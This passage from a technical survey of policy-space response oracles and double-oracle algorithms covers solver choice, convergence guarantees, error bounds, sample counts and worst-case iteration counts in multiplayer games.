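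Regularisation reduces precision, because training against approximate equilibria guarantees only that the final population contains an approximate equilibrium. Wang and Wellman suggest switching to the exact equilibrium late in a run if precision matters.

### Learning or choosing the solver automatically

Because the best amount of regularisation varies, some researchers have tried to automate the choice. *Neural Auto-Curricula* (Feng, Slumbers and colleagues, 2021) replaces the solver with a neural network that takes the payoff matrix and outputs the weights. The network must handle a matrix that grows with each iteration, and reordering the policies must not change the weight each one gets. One version processes every entry separately, averages the results along each row, and combines each entry with its row's average to compute that row's weight.

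Each training step ran the whole PSRO loop for a fixed number of iterations, measured the exploitability of the final mixture, and adjusted the network to lower it. This required working out how each early mixture weight affected every later policy, which takes a lot of computation, so the effects were traced back through only the last few iterations. An alternative that was also tested randomly perturbs the network and compares the final results, which needs no information about how the best responses were trained.

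The learned solver matched or beat PSRO with hand-designed solvers in several small games. After training on Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards, it also outperformed PSRO on Leduc poker, a larger game. Both are simplified poker games, so this is evidence of transfer between similar games.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Self-adaptive PSRO*, learned how to combine existing solvers. They first compared uniform weights, projected replicator dynamics and alpha-rank, a ranking method based on evolution, on matrix games. No solver was best throughout a run. Uniform weights did best early but then got stuck at a high NashConv. Switching solvers partway through a run gave better results than staying with one.

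Their method computes a weighted average of the three solvers' mixtures and can change the weights at every iteration. It also chooses how long to train each new policy and how much of the previous policy's network to reuse as a starting point. A Transformer, the type of network behind language models, is trained on data from earlier runs and makes these choices based on the current run so far. The method outperformed the baselines on a range of two-player zero-sum games. Li and colleagues say the trained model can transfer to other games without further tuning, so users would not have to tune PSRO for each game.

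Language models can also write solvers as code. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, one such solver matched or beat the best standard one in three-player Leduc poker.

### Which solver is best?

If we judge double oracle by the exploitability of its equilibrium mixture and fictitious play by that of its uniform mixture, we confuse how good each population is with how good each solver is at picking a final mixture from it. Wellman and colleagues therefore recommend using the same rule to evaluate every population, whichever solver produced it. When Wang and Wellman did this in Leduc poker, regularised replicator dynamics still improved faster than double oracle and projected replicator dynamics. Li and colleagues deliberately judged each solver by its own mixture, so part of the uniform solver's poor finish may come from the mixture rather than the policies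 it found.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, used population exploitability, the lowest exploitability that any mixture over a population can reach. Their largest test was Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes, with 13 cards. Every method got the same number of steps of play. They tested the solvers in standard PSRO, in a version where all policies share one network, and in a version that rewards new policies for being different. The table gives averages over four runs, where lower is better:

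| Solver | Standard, 19.2 million steps | Standard, 153.6 million steps | Shared network, 153.6 million steps | Reward for difference, 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.193 | 0.142 | 0.211 |
| Alpha-rank | 0.459 | 0.178 | 0.132 | 0.160 |
| Uniform | 0.500 | 0.230 | 0.170 | 0.149 |
| Projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.366 | 0.334 | 0.309 |

Projected replicator dynamics, the winner in 2017, came last in every column. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the 2017 comparison used a much smaller game and left out the other three solvers. The uniform solver again did better than the equilibrium early on and worse at the end of standard PSRO, although the gap was much smaller than either solver's gap to projected replicator dynamics. With the reward for difference, the uniform solver finished first. In standard PSRO, the final gap between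 Nash and alpha-rank was smaller than the spread between repeated runs, so their order there means little.

There is also a theoretical reason not to expect one solver to be best in every game. Zhang and colleagues consider solvers that use only the restricted game's payoffs. They prove that for any such solver and any number of policies, there is a symmetric zero-sum game on which PSRO with that solver either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every policy first, even if each best response is exact. A different solver would solve some of these games within a few iterations, but choosing it requires knowing payoffs from outside the population. Their method estimates some of that information through extra training, and reached 0.046 in the Goofspiel test with the same number of steps.

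## When does the algorithm reach an equilibrium?

Double oracle uses exact payoffs, exact best responses and a Nash solver, and it always ends at an equilibrium of the full game if the game has finitely many policies. PSRO has a weaker guarantee, and how much weaker can sometimes be calculated.

### The proof for double oracle

The oracle only needs to consider deterministic policies, because against a fixed opponent a mixture earns the weighted average of what its members earn, so its best member does at least as well. In each iteration, the solver computes an equilibrium (σ₁, σ₂) of the restricted game, and the oracle finds a best response β₁ to σ₂ and a best response β₂ to σ₁.

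- At least one best response is missing from its player's population. The run adds it, and that population grows.
- Both best responses are already in the populations. Because (σ₁, σ₂) is an equilibrium of the restricted game, no policy in player 1's population earns more against σ₂ than σ₁ does, and that includes β₁. But β₁ earns the most that any policy in the full game can earn against σ₂, so player 1 has no profitable deviation anywhere. The same holds for player 2, and (σ₁, σ₂) is an equilibrium of the full game.

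If the players have N₁ and N₂ possible policies and each population starts with one, at most N₁ + N₂ − 2 iterations can add a policy, after which the second case must occur. McMahan and colleagues proved convergence in 2003, and this short version of the argument comes from *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024). The argument works for any number of players and does not require zero-sum payoffs, although the restricted game may then be hard to solve.

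The proof gives almost no information about speed. For the toy poker game with 13 cards and about 67 million policies per player, it guarantees only that the run ends within 134 million iterations. The result can also get worse along the way, as it did in the A-B-C game.

### Which solvers keep the guarantee?

The second case of the proof depends on the Nash solver. Against a mixture that is not an equilibrium of the restricted game, the best response can be a policy the population already has, even though the full game contains a policy the run still needs. Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*, built a symmetric zero-sum game in which this happens to alpha-rank. With numbers filled in, the first player's payoffs are:

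| | A | B | C | D | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | −10 | 1 | 10 | −0.01 |
| **B** | 10 | 0 | −100 | 1 | −0.01 |
| **C** | −1 | 100 | 0 | −10 | −0.01 |
| **D** | −10 | −1 | 10 | 0 | −0.01 |
| **X** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

X beats every other strategy by a tiny margin, and the only equilibrium is for both players to choose it. A run that starts from C adds D, then A, then B. Alpha-rank then gives A and B a weight of 1/3 each and C and D 1/6 each. Against that mixture, C earns about 31, mostly from its huge win over B, while X earns 0.01. The oracle therefore returns C, which is already in the population, so the run stops without adding X.

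A Nash solver adds the same policies up to this point, but then finds X. In a symmetric zero-sum game, no policy in the population earns more than 0 against the equilibrium mixture, and X earns 0.01, so X is the best response. Muller and colleagues fixed the problem with alpha-rank by changing the oracle instead of the solver. Their oracle looks for the policy that beats the largest weighted share of the population, by any margin, and X beats all of those policies.

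Rectified Nash fails in a similar way. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed it to make populations more varied. Each policy in the equilibrium mixture gets its own training run, against only the opponents it beats or ties. McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020), in *Pipeline PSRO*, tested it on rock-paper-scissors with a fourth policy that beats each of the others by 2/5. Once the population holds rock, paper and scissors, rock trains against an even mixture of rock and scissors. Rock earns 1/2 against that mixture and the fourth policy earns only 2/5, so the oracle returns rock. Paper and scissors likewise return themselves. The run stops with exploitability 2/5 because it never adds the fourth policy, which is the best response to the full mixture.

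A solver that stops near an equilibrium can still guarantee an approximate one. If no player can gain more than λ by switching to another policy in their population, and the populations already contain the best responses, then no player can gain more than λ in the full game. Under those conditions, regularised replicator dynamics, which stops at a chosen threshold, ends at an approximate equilibrium with epsilon no larger than that threshold. A trainer can also tighten the threshold during the run, but the rate of tightening affects how many samples are needed. *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (Tang, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) shows that one earlier algorithm, whose threshold shrinks exponentially, can need a number of samples exponential in the number of information states, and it proposes a schedule that needs only polynomially many.

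Fictitious play has a different kind of guarantee. When the oracle returns an old policy, the algorithm adds another copy and continues, and in two-player zero-sum games the average of its policies approaches equilibrium in the limit.

Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, note that in a finite game PSRO converges even if the policies it adds are not best responses, as long as it keeps adding new ones. In the worst case, the populations grow to include every policy in the game. Zhang and colleagues use this freedom in a method that trains several candidates and keeps the one that most reduces population exploitability. With exact responses, this method also reaches an equilibrium in finitely many iterations, provided that the response to the Nash mixture is always among the candidates and is chosen in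 any tie.

Training policies in parallel can also break the guarantee. The parallel variant from 2017 fixes the number of policies in advance, and McAleer and colleagues point out that this number may be too small to support an equilibrium. Their Pipeline PSRO keeps the original guarantee because the lowest unfinished policy trains only against frozen ones, as in ordinary PSRO, while the others start training early.

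### Games with infinitely many strategies

Some games offer a continuum of choices, such as how much to bid or how to divide an army, and the counting proof fails because there are infinitely many strategies. For two-player zero-sum games of this kind, Adam, Horčík and colleagues (2020) proved in *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* that double oracle stops after finitely many iterations at an approximate equilibrium, for any positive tolerance. This equilibrium mixes finitely many strategies. The proof assumes that the payoff changes continuously with the strategies and that each strategy set is compact, which for lists of numbers means bounded and including its boundary.

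A new strategy very close to an old one earns almost the same payoff. The old one cannot improve on the restricted equilibrium, so the new one can improve on it only slightly. Any response that gains more than the tolerance must therefore lie some minimum distance from all of that player's earlier strategies, and a bounded set can contain only finitely many such points.

One of the games that Adam and colleagues solved shows how this works. Each player picks a number between −1 and 1, and player 1 receives

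u(x, y) = 5xy − 2x² − 2xy² − y

Changing x changes the payoff by at most 11 times as much, and changing y changes it by at most 10 times as much. So a new response that gains player 1 more than 0.1 must be more than 0.009 away from all of player 1's earlier choices, and one that gains player 2 more than 0.1 must be more than 0.01 away from all of player 2's. The interval has room for about 220 such points for player 1 and 200 for player 2, so the run must stop within about 420 iterations, though this bound is very loose. At equilibrium, player 1 always picks 0.2, and player 2 picks 1 with probability 0.78 and −1 with probability 0.22.

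With a tolerance of zero, the run may continue forever and its mixtures may never converge. Adam and colleagues give an example in which player 1 has a duplicate of every strategy. The run can alternate between originals and duplicates, so the mixtures keep changing even though the payoffs converge. They prove that some subsequence of the mixtures always converges, and that the limit of any convergent subsequence is an equilibrium.

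They also tested a version of Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide their forces among battlefields. In the usual version, a tiny advantage wins a whole battlefield, so the payoff is discontinuous and the theorem does not apply. They smoothed the payoff by requiring a margin c for a full win. Convergence depended heavily on the initial strategies. With three battlefields, starting from the three allocations that put everything on one field converged much faster than starting from a random point. The margin c seemed to affect convergence more than the number of battlefields did.

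*Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (Kroupa and Votroubek, 2021) extended the theorem to any number of players and to payoffs that need not sum to zero. In 100 random five-player games with polynomial payoffs, the algorithm took about 5 iterations and 0.78 seconds on average to find an equilibrium to within 0.01. The theorem assumes an oracle that finds the global optimum, which the paper's polynomial solvers can do. For some other games the paper used local solvers, which worked well, but the theorem does not cover them.

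An oracle with a known error can be enough to reach an approximate equilibrium. *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (2023) gives an algorithm for infinite zero-sum games that reaches an approximate equilibrium whose error is at most a constant multiple of the oracle's, provided the bound on the number of oracle calls is finite. At each step, the algorithm limits only one player to a finite set of strategies. That player gradually adjusts its weights on those strategies while the unrestricted player best-responds, and the algorithm then adds these responses to the unrestricted player's own finite set.

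### The effect of approximate responses and payoffs

In PSRO the responses and the payoffs both contain errors. If we know how large the errors can be, we can bound how far the final mixture is from equilibrium. Write u₁ for player 1's true payoff and û₁ for the estimate, and suppose that

- the oracle's response β₁ earns within ε of the best possible against σ₂;
- every estimated entry is within δ of its true value, including the entries for the newest policies;
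- the run stops when each player's estimated gain, which for player 1 is û₁(β₁, σ₂) − û₁(σ₁, σ₂), is at most τ.

A mixture's payoff is a weighted average of matrix entries, so its estimate is also within δ. The most that player 1 could really gain by deviating is then

max u₁(π₁′, σ₂) − u₁(σ₁, σ₂)

≤ u₁(β₁, σ₂) + ε − u₁(σ₁, σ₂)

≤ û₁(β₁, σ₂) + δ + ε − û₁(σ₁, σ₂) + δ

≤ ε + τ + 2δ

The same steps apply to player 2. With ε = 0.03, τ = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, no player can gain more than 0.15, and two thirds of that bound comes from errors in the payoff estimates. In a two-player zero-sum game, the errors in the two estimates of the mixtures' own payoff cancel when we add the players' gains. Exploitability, the average gain, is then at most ε + τ + δ, or 0.10 in the example.

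None of these steps depends on how the solver chose σ₁ and σ₂, so the bound holds for any solver once the run has passed the stopping test. The solver does affect whether the run ever passes it. In a finite game, the run always passes if the solver returns a Nash equilibrium of the estimated matrix, because a response that is already in the population then has an estimated gain of at most 0.

### How many games does the matrix need?

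The sampling formula of Wellman and colleagues rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results is likely to be from its true value. For payoffs between −1 and 1, N entries and 95% confidence, the number of games per entry becomes

m ≥ (2/δ²) · ln(40N)

where δ is the largest error allowed in any entry, as in the bound above. For a 20 × 20 matrix and δ = 0.05, m is 800 × ln(16,000), or about 7,700 games per entry and 3.1 million in all. Other cases, also at 95% confidence, are:

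| Matrix | δ | Games per entry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 0.05 | 7,700 | 3.1 million |
| 20 × 20, symmetric zero-sum | 0.05 | 7,100 | 1.4 million |
| 20 × 20 | 0.025 | 31,000 | 12.4 million |
| 40 × 40 | 0.05 | 8,900 | 14.2 million |

Halving the error requires four times as many games. Doubling the population quadruples the number of entries in the payoff matrix but barely changes the number of games needed for each entry. In the symmetric game, only 190 of the 400 entries need simulation.

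### Neural networks as oracles

Simulating more games reduces δ, and the trainer chooses τ. Nobody knows ε when the oracle is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, so the bound cannot be calculated.

The number of possible networks is finite, but it is too large to help in practice either. Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks*, observe that it is finite because computers store parameters with limited precision. But a network with 1,000 parameters of 32 bits each has up to 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. If we instead treat the parameters as continuous and bounded, the theorem of Adam and colleagues would cover many networks. However, it requires the best response among all networks, and training usually finds only a local optimum.

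Suppose the oracle in the A-B-C game cannot learn C. When the population is A and B, the equilibrium puts all the weight on B, and the oracle finds nothing that beats it. The run stops with a measured exploitability of 0, while the true value is 10. Any measurement of exploitability that relies on the same oracle will have the same error. Bighashdel and colleagues note in their 2026 paper on sample efficiency that exact NashConv is available only in small discrete games, so larger experiments report estimates from learned responses.

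In a few games, a trainer can recognise a best response without searching for a better one. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) describes a game in which the attacker chooses from a finite library of policies, so a program can check them all. The opposing side's responses come from deep reinforcement learning with no error bound, so the paper calls its result an "empirical equilibrium". However, the expected number of captures cannot fall below zero. If the opposing side reaches zero, its response must be optimal, and the result is a true equilibrium as long as the payoff estimates are accurate.

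An imperfect oracle can still converge, according to Bighashdel and colleagues' survey, if it has some chance of finding a profitable deviation whenever one exists. In a finite game with a Nash solver, every such deviation is a policy not yet in the population, so repeated attempts eventually find all the policies needed. But the trainer can't tell whether a failed search means that no improvement exists, and in practice doesn't know the oracle's success rate either. If that rate is 1%, the oracle has a 37% chance of missing an existing improvement in 100 independent attempts and a 5% chance in 300.

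McAleer and colleagues give a reason to expect that weaker responses can still be useful. They prove that in a symmetric zero-sum game, if the population lacks some of the policies in a full-game equilibrium mixture, at least one of the missing policies does not lose to the restricted equilibrium. The full equilibrium mixture cannot lose to any opponent, and its members already in the population earn at most 0 against the restricted equilibrium. If all the missing members lost, the whole mixture would lose, which is impossible. An oracle that can only find policies that don't lose could therefore still find one that the equilibrium needs, though this is not guaranteed.

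Oliehoek and colleagues define a weaker goal that a limited oracle can reach. Let f₁ and f₂ be the two players' response procedures, with whatever computing budget they have. A pair of mixtures is a resource-bounded Nash equilibrium if neither procedure, used once, finds an improvement:

u₁(σ₁, σ₂) ≥ u₁(f₁(σ₂), σ₂)

u₂(σ₁, σ₂) ≥ u₂(σ₁, f₂(σ₁))

If both players' oracles always come within ε of a best response, a resource-bounded equilibrium is an ordinary approximate equilibrium with the same ε. In the A-B-C game with an oracle that cannot learn C, both players choosing B is a resource-bounded equilibrium.

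Oliehoek and colleagues prove that double oracle with such procedures terminates at a resource-bounded equilibrium. The proof assumes that each procedure always returns the best policy it can compute. Real training depends on random starting values and can miss a policy that it would find on another attempt. In their experiments they therefore discarded the response after a failed search and continued for a fixed number of iterations.

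Those experiments concerned generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces artificial data and a classifier tries to distinguish it from real data. To measure exploitability, the researchers trained new attackers of various sizes against the finished solutions. In a task with nine clusters of data points, even small attackers could exploit an ordinary generative adversarial network. The mixture from the researchers' version of double oracle had exploitability near zero, even against large attackers. This measure is not an exact distance from equilibrium, because it can fall below zero, which is impossible with true best responses. But attackers larger than the networks in the population can reveal weaknesses that the training oracle would miss.

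## How many iterations can it take?

Double oracle always stops in a finite game, but the proof only guarantees that it does so within roughly as many iterations as there are policies. In a sequential game, the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of decisions. In 2024, Zhang and Sandholm published the first examples of games in which a run takes exponentially many iterations. Their results assume exact payoffs and exact best responses, so training errors do not cause the slowness.

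### An equilibrium that needs every policy

In the first game, player 1 writes a string of k zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and player 2 tries to guess each digit as it is written. Player 2 wins 1 if the whole string matches, and otherwise player 1 wins 1. The rules are simple, because at each step all that matters is whether the digits have matched so far. But each player has 2ᵏ possible strings, and at equilibrium both choose each one equally often. An exact equilibrium for 20 digits therefore needs 1,048,576 policies per player, whatever the starting point.

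A good approximation takes far fewer iterations. Suppose both populations contain the same t strings. At the restricted equilibrium player 2 guesses correctly with probability 1/t, so player 1 earns 1 − 2/t on average. Player 1 could earn 1 by switching to a string outside the population, a gain of 2/t, while player 2 cannot gain by switching. Exploitability, the average of the two gains, is therefore 1/t. Player 1 adds a new string in one iteration and player 2 adds the same string in the next, so the populations reach t strings after about 2t iterations. After 200 iterations exploitability is 0.01, however long the strings are.

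### The bigger-number game

Zhang and Sandholm's second game also rules out a good approximation. Both players choose a number at the same time, and the player with the higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly 1. Equal numbers draw. With the numbers 0 to 15, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose 15.

Suppose both players start with 0. Against 0, the number 1 earns 2 and every other number earns at most 1, so the oracle returns 1. In the restricted game with 0 and 1, both players choose 1, and the best response to that is 2. The run continues like this:

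| Iteration | Both players choose | Best response | Each player's possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 15 | 14 | 15 | 2 |
| 16 | 15 | nothing better | 0 |

Exploitability stays at 2, the highest value the game allows, until the population includes 15. A trainer watching it would see no progress for 15 iterations and then a drop to zero.

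A different meta-strategy solver would not help. If the largest number in a mixture is m, every number above m + 1 earns exactly 1 against it, while m + 1 earns more than 1 because it beats m by exactly 1. The best response is therefore never larger than m + 1, so the largest number in the population can rise by at most 1 per iteration. Stopping early doesn't help either, because 15 earns at least 1 against any mixture of smaller numbers, which makes the exploitability of every such mixture at least 1.

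Sixteen iterations are not many, but a short sequential game can let players choose from a huge range of numbers. Each player writes a number in binary, one digit per move, without seeing the other's digits. Four moves give the numbers 0 to 15, and k moves give 2ᵏ numbers. The result can be worked out by tracking only five cases: the numbers are equal so far, either player leads by exactly 1, or either player leads by more. A lead of 1 stays at 1 only if the leader writes 0 next and the other player writes 1, as in 1000 (eight) against 0111 (seven). Any other pair of digits makes the lead larger, and a larger lead never shrinks back to 1.

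With 20 moves, the game has about 100 states. Double oracle starting from 0 needs 1,048,575 iterations to reach the highest number, even though the equilibrium policy is to write 1 every time. Starting from random numbers helps only a little, because the higher of two random numbers is on average two thirds of the way up, which leaves about 350,000 iterations.

### How much depends on ties

In a weaker version of the game, the bigger number always wins 1, so every other number is an equally good response to 0. A run is slow only if the oracle returns the next number up each time. If it picked a best response at random, a run with one shared population would climb from 0 to the largest of a million numbers in about 14 iterations on average.

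Zhang and Sandholm therefore state for each game what a slow run requires. They call a choice adversarial if, whenever several options are equally good, it is the one that prolongs the run most. All five games below take exponentially many iterations in k:

| Game | Type | Policies per player at equilibrium | What a slow run requires | Error it cannot get below quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the string | Zero-sum, fully observable | Exponentially many in k | Nothing | Exponentially small in k |
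| Bigger number | Zero-sum, hidden moves | 1 | Random start | A constant |
| Weak bigger number | Zero-sum, fully observable | 1 | Random start, adversarial best responses | A constant |
| Incrementing game | Not zero-sum, tree | 1 | Adversarial start and restricted equilibria | About 1/k |
| Matching pennies plus easy games | Zero-sum, fully observable, tree | 2 | Adversarial start, restricted equilibria and best responses | About 1/k |

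In a tree game, all possible courses of play form a tree of moderate size. Linear programming easily solves zero-sum tree games directly, so exponential slowness on them is a weakness of double oracle, not of the problem. However, the proofs for tree games need adversarial choices.

The last game in the table shows the effect of those choices. Chance picks one of k situations, and both players then choose 0 or 1. In the first situation, player 1 wins if both choose the same number. In all the others, player 2 wins only if player 1 chooses 0 and player 2 chooses 1, so player 1 should always choose 1 there. In the slow run, player 2 keeps switching to a new policy that is no better than the old one, and player 1 keeps adding a response that works only against the policy player 2 has just dropped. With ten situations, player 1 could still gain 0.2 after 500 iterations.

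Adding a response only if it gains more than a minimum would stop this run, because player 2's new policies gain nothing. This rule would not help in the bigger-number game, where each response gains 2. Zhang and Sandholm left open whether the rule guarantees fast convergence in zero-sum tree games, and whether exponentially slow runs exist in tree games without all of the adversarial choices. Neither question seems to have a published answer as of December 2026. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) still lists plain double oracle among the methods with no bound on their convergence rate.

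### When the solver is to blame

Every solver is slow in the bigger-number game. In other games, one solver can be slow where another is fast. Zhang and colleagues proved that for any solver that uses only the restricted game's payoffs, there is such a game with N policies in which that solver either fails or takes at least N − 1 iterations.

The proof constructs the game as the run proceeds. The solver's mixture depends only on payoffs between policies already in the population, so the proof can choose the next policy's payoffs after the mixture is fixed. It chooses them so that the new policy beats every earlier one and is the best response to the current mixture, but was not the best response to any previous mixture. The last policy is the equilibrium because it beats all the others, and the oracle could not have returned it for any earlier mixture. If at some stage an old policy exploits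 the mixture strongly enough, the oracle may return that one instead, and the run can then stall forever.

The second theorem shows that a better choice of weights can avoid the delay. For any given solver and any odd number S up to N, there is a game whose equilibrium uses S policies, on which the given solver is as slow as before and another solver finishes within S + 2 iterations. If only one of 100 policies is in the equilibrium, the other solver needs at most 3 iterations instead of 99. Once the population has three policies, the faster solver uses payoffs from the full game to find weights that make the missing equilibrium policies best responses.

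Zhang and colleagues' own method, which trains several candidates and keeps the one that most improves the population, has a bound between these extremes. With M candidates per round, the expected number of iterations on their hard games is at most

2 + 2S / (1 − (1 − c)^(M−1))

or N − 1 if that is smaller. Here c is a constant between 0 and 1 that depends on the game. With one equilibrium policy and many candidates, the bound approaches 4. The theorem covers only the games built for the proof, and Zhang and colleagues describe a bound for general games as challenging.

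### Equal weights and Karlin's conjecture

Fictitious play trains each policy against the plain average of all earlier ones, and this average approaches equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors it plays rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on. Exploitability is about 0.022 after 900 steps and 0.0022 after 90,000, shrinking in proportion to t^(−1/2), where t is the number of steps.

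In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the error of fictitious play shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/2) in every two-player zero-sum game, where t is the number of iterations. The proven rate was only t^(−1/(m+n−2)) when one player has m policies and the other has n, or t^(−1/18) if both have ten. Daskalakis and Pan showed in 2014 that the conjecture fails if an adversary breaks ties between best responses, but the version without such ties stayed open for another decade.

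That version is false as well. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, constructed a game with ten moves per player in which exploitability shrinks only like t^(−1/3), even though no ties occur after the first step. The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors. Fictitious play spends a long stretch in one copy before moving to the next, and the links cancel much of the progress.

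Fictitious play can be even slower. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, proved that for every whole number q ≥ 2 there is a game with (q + 1)² − 5 moves per player in which exploitability shrinks like t^(−1/q). Both players start with a prescribed move, and each then has only one best response at every step. The construction starts from rock-paper-scissors and builds each game from the previous one, adding moves so that fictitious play repeats long stretches of its play in the smaller game. A formal proof in the proof-checking language Lean confirms the construction.

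| q | Moves per player | Exploitability shrinks like | Extra steps needed to reduce it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | t^(−1/2) | 100 times as many |
| 3 | 11 | t^(−1/3) | 1,000 times as many |
| 4 | 20 | t^(−1/4) | 10,000 times as many |
| 8 | 76 | t^(−1/8) | 100 million times as many |

No single exponent therefore works for all games, and the number of steps is not bounded by any polynomial in the number of policies and the inverse of the error. Zhang and Sandholm had listed the existence of such a bound as an open problem in 2024. The new games have an exponent of about 1/√n for n moves, while the old guarantee allows one as small as about 1/(2n), so the true worst case lies between the two. It is still unclear which properties of a game ensure Karlin's rate, though earlier work had established it for some families, including generalised rock-paper-scissors with suitable starting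 moves and tie-breaking.

For PSRO, these results apply to the uniform solver when the final strategy is the uniform average. In the game with 76 moves, double oracle with one shared population stops after adding at most 75 policies. A run that trains against an equally weighted mix of its population but plays an equilibrium of that population at the end also does not have to wait for the average to settle, once it has found the moves it needs.

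### Mixing at every decision

PSRO draws one policy at the start of a game and follows it to the end, which can be wasteful when a game has many separate decisions. *XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two games of rock-paper-scissors. Player 1 chooses which one to play, and Player 2 sees the choice. Player 2 has nine policies, one for each pair of moves. An equilibrium needs only three of them, with Player 2 playing rock in both games, paper in both or scissors in both with probability 1/3 each. But PSRO with exact best responses added all nine in 122 of 150 runs from random starting populations.

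XDO (extensive-form double oracle) builds a restricted game in which a player may choose, at every information state, any action that some policy in the population would choose there. If the population contains "rock in both games" and "paper in both games", PSRO can mix only those two policies. XDO can also play rock in the first game and paper in the second, without training a policy that does so.

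This gives a much better guarantee. Each iteration before the last must add at least one new action at some information state, because otherwise the best response would already be available in the restricted game. The number of iterations is therefore at most the number of information states, counting those at the end of the game.

McAleer and colleagues compare the bounds on a game in which chance picks one of several identical matching games. With ten matching games and three actions in each, the general guarantee is at most 118,098 iterations for PSRO and 80 for XDO. A closer analysis lowers XDO's bound to 6. For PSRO, they could prove only that it needs at least 21 iterations in a slightly altered version of the game. The exponential figure for PSRO is therefore only an upper bound here, and it may be far too high.

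Sequence-form double oracle, which Bosansky and colleagues proposed in 2014, is also guaranteed to finish in a polynomial number of iterations in tree games. It restricts players to the sequences of moves that appear in earlier best responses. XDO adds actions at every information state, including states the new policy would not reach, so its restricted game grows faster and it needs fewer iterations. In Leduc poker with exact best responses, XDO was less exploitable after 7 iterations than PSRO after 150.

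An XDO iteration takes more computation because the restricted game is a sequential game instead of a small matrix. In the worst case, the restricted game grows into the full game. For games too large to store, McAleer and colleagues use a neural version in which a player chooses, at every decision, which policy from the population picks the next action. It beat PSRO on a modified Leduc poker with many duplicated actions, but by a smaller margin than exact XDO did, because solving the restricted game took a large share of the training.

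### Updating the weights without solving the restricted game

*Online Double Oracle* (2021) learns the policies' weights while the population grows, instead of solving the restricted game exactly. Each round, it updates the weights with Hedge, which makes each policy's weight grow exponentially with its total payoff. It also looks for a best response to the opponent's recent average play. If that response is a new policy, the algorithm adds it to the population and resets all weights to be equal.

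After T rounds, exploitability is at most a constant times

√(n ln n / T)

where n is the size of the larger final population. The total number of policies in the game does not appear, so the bound is useful if the run ends with a small population. It does not contradict Zhang and Sandholm's results, because in the bigger-number game the final population contains nearly every number. For cases in which n turns out to be large, the 2021 paper also combines the method with any other learning algorithm. The combined regret, meaning the total shortfall compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight, exceeds the other algorithm's by at most 2√(T log T).

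The reset discards the information accumulated in the weights. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki avoid this by giving a new policy the weight it would have had if it had been there from the beginning. This takes little compute, because a policy's total past payoff equals the number of rounds times its payoff against the opponent's average strategy. Suppose two old policies have weights 2 and 1 and a new one gets weight 3. The mixture becomes (1/3, 1/6, 1/2), while a reset would make it (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

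This improves the bound to a constant times √(n / T), provided that new policies do not take up too much of the mixture when they are added. The bound covers only deviations to policies the run has already found. In Kuhn poker, the population contained an almost exact equilibrium after about 20 best-response searches, compared with about 55 with resets. But when Wang and colleagues deliberately made the best responses inaccurate, the played mixture was more exploitable than with resets in both Leduc poker and a small version of Goofspiel. Reducing the influence of past play fixed this, although the best amount of reduction differed between games. PSRO's responses are always inaccurate, so the improved bound may matter less for PSRO.

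### Few iterations can still be expensive

XDO's guarantee limits the number of iterations but not the work in each one. XDO solves each restricted game with counterfactual regret minimisation, which passes through the game tree many times and shifts probability towards actions that would have earned more. The number of passes grows with the inverse square of the allowed error. XDO halves this error whenever it expands the restricted game, so each restricted game can need four times as many passes as the one before. After ten halvings, a restricted game can need about a million times as many passes as the first.

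The number of restricted games can be as large as the number of information states, which leads to the exponential complexity that Tang and colleagues proved in 2023. Their alternative, periodic double oracle, looks for a best response after a fixed number of passes. If the response contains a new action, the restricted game grows; otherwise, it stays the same. The algorithm therefore avoids spending a long time solving an early restricted game precisely, which would be pointless if that game still lacks important actions.

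*Sample-Efficient Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle in Extensive-Form Games* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares the work needed to reach an error ε. In the formulas below, which omit constants and logarithms, r is the number of restricted games, A the number of actions per decision, X the size of the final restricted game and ε₀ the error allowed at the start.

| Algorithm | Game states visited |
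|---|---|
| Online double oracle, adapted to sequential games | r²X³/ε² |
| XDO | rAX³/ε² + 4ʳAX³/ε₀² |
| Periodic double oracle | rAX³/ε² |
| Adaptive double oracle | rAX³/ε² |
| Adaptive double oracle with sampling | rAX²/ε² |

The adaptive version sets the interval between searches by a formula, so the trainer does not have to tune it. The choice of interval mattered in the 2023 experiments. Searching after every 50 or 100 passes worked best in Leduc poker. In Oshi-Zumo, a bidding game played on a board, long intervals were slow at first but eventually gave the lowest exploitability. The sampling version visits only part of the tree in each pass.

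### What happens in practice

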